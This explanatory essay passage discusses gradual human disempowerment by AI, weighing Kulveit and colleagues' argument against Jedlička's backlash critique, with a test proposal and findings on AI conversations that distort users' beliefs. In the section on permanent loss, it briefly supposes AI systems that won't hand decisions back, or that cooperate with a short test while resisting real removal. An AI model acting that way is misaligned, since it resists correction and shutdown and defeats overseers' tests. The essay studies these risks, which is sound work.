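1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
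3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to others. A company that profits from replacing its workers, for example, can spend more on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. If enough systems drift away from what people want, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and they may struggle even to survive.

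The threat from a state's reduced need for human supporters depends on how strong the unintended influence in the second step is. The threat is serious if the state looks after people mainly because it needs soldiers and taxpayers, and smaller if voters and courts can control the state even when it no longer needs their support. Kulveit and colleagues note that the importance of this influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The step is hard to test for the same reason.

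The argument also needs a reason why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. One possible reason is that a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose out to rivals that don't, so a rule protecting human roles works badly unless most firms or countries adopt it. Another is that a remedy in one area can create dependence in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the government for money and it no longer needs their taxes.

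People could also grow richer while they lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from an absolute form in which people can't meet basic needs. The relative form seems easier to miss, because few residents will ask who makes the town's decisions if its services improve and its taxes fall every year.

### Whether loyal AI systems would prevent it

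One reply is that AI systems that reliably do what their users want would keep serving people. They could explain laws, bargain for their users and warn them when they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning individual systems is not enough, because society can drift even while each system does exactly what its user asks.

In a simple example, two towns compete for the same employers, and each can leave planning decisions to people or hand them to a faster AI system. The table shows one town's payoff.

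| | Other town keeps people in charge | Other town hands over |
|---|---|---|
| This town keeps people in charge | 3 | 1 |
| This town hands over | 4 | 2 |

Each town gains by handing decisions to AI, whatever the other town does. A perfectly loyal AI adviser in each town would therefore recommend it, and each town would end up with 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept people in charge. The advisers could instead suggest an agreement to keep people in charge, but it would work only if somebody could enforce it.

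The reply is right that loyal AI would help, especially if everyone had a capable adviser and still had votes or property to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates that speak for people among the possible remedies. But they disagree with the reply about whether good advice is enough for people nobody needs.

### Backlash and other social responses

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios from a sociological perspective. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it, and so treat people as onlookers.

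Jedlička points out that people act on what they believe is happening, as when bank customers who expect a failure cause it by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly produce strikes, new parties or strict laws before AI is capable of taking control. Jedlička calls a response strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity". His examples of earlier resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise.

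Jedlička expects outcomes to differ between countries because of the European Union's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and the lighter rules in the United States. A country that kept people in charge could preserve skills and institutions for others to copy, so the loss might not be as global or permanent as Kulveit and colleagues describe. They argue, however, that such a country might become too weak economically to have much influence.

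Some of the mechanisms that Jedlička lists could speed up the loss instead. Early choices of technology can be hard to undo, like the choice of a railway's track gauge. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it. He also accepts that revolts can fail and strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment remains possible.

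His criticism is a little too strong in one respect, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and culture could restrain one another, and they discuss how AI policing might prevent a revolt. But they say little about organised resistance, and there are good historical reasons to expect some. The critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

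### Reasons the loss could be permanent, and a way to test

Even successful resistance helps only if people can then run things themselves. Any one of the three obstacles Boudreaux named (AI systems that won't hand decisions back, lost skills and the cost of removal) could prevent that.

Suppose the nine-member council is deciding whether to return the planning of its water supply to people. If the four AI members vote against the change, all five people must support it. Even then, the town needs engineers who can plan without the system, and money to pay them while services are disrupted. These problems can make each other worse. Retraining people adds to the cost, a higher cost gives the council a reason to wait, and people lose more skills in the meantime.

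RAND has proposed testing whether people could take back decisions they have delegated. The council could switch off its planning system for a week, have people make the decisions, and record the delays, errors and extra spending. Repeating the test each year would show whether taking over was becoming harder. Staff shouldn't know the date far in advance, or the council might hire experts for the week and learn only that experts can do the work.

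A test like this would measure skill but do little to preserve it. One week a year is about 2 per cent of working time, and in the simulation by Park and colleagues, doing even 10 per cent of tasks without AI raised final skill only from 0.16 to 0.22. A successful week also wouldn't prove that the AI systems would accept permanent removal, because a system could cooperate with a short test and still resist real removal. For permanent removal, people need control of the power supply, passwords and equipment, which the council can check directly.

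### Evidence from people who use AI

*Who's in Charge?* reports in full the Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations mentioned earlier. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal topics such as relationships and health.

In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged. Some later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". These cases show that harm sometimes happens, but the main figures measure only the potential for harm, because researchers usually can't see what users do afterwards.

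Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This trend comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, so it may partly reflect a change in who gave feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any particular model.

The most relevant finding for the council is that users rated these conversations higher than average. If council members also like having an AI system make up their minds for them, asking whether they are satisfied won't reveal a loss of influence. But the study covers private users of one company's product, so it isn't direct evidence about groups that vote. A rare problem could still affect a council if all its members consulted the same system about the same proposal, because they might then all err in the same direction.

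Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Suppose that, in six months, an AI system went from leading almost none of a company's research projects to leading a quarter of them. If the company reviewed its delegation only once a year, it could miss most of that rise.

Even an up-to-date figure wouldn't show how much power people had lost, because leading a project differs from having the authority to decide what the company does. Supervisors might have lost very little power if they often rejected the system's plans and could do the work themselves, but a great deal if they approved nearly everything and no longer followed the details. To tell which, the company would need to know how often they overruled the system and how well they could do the work without it.
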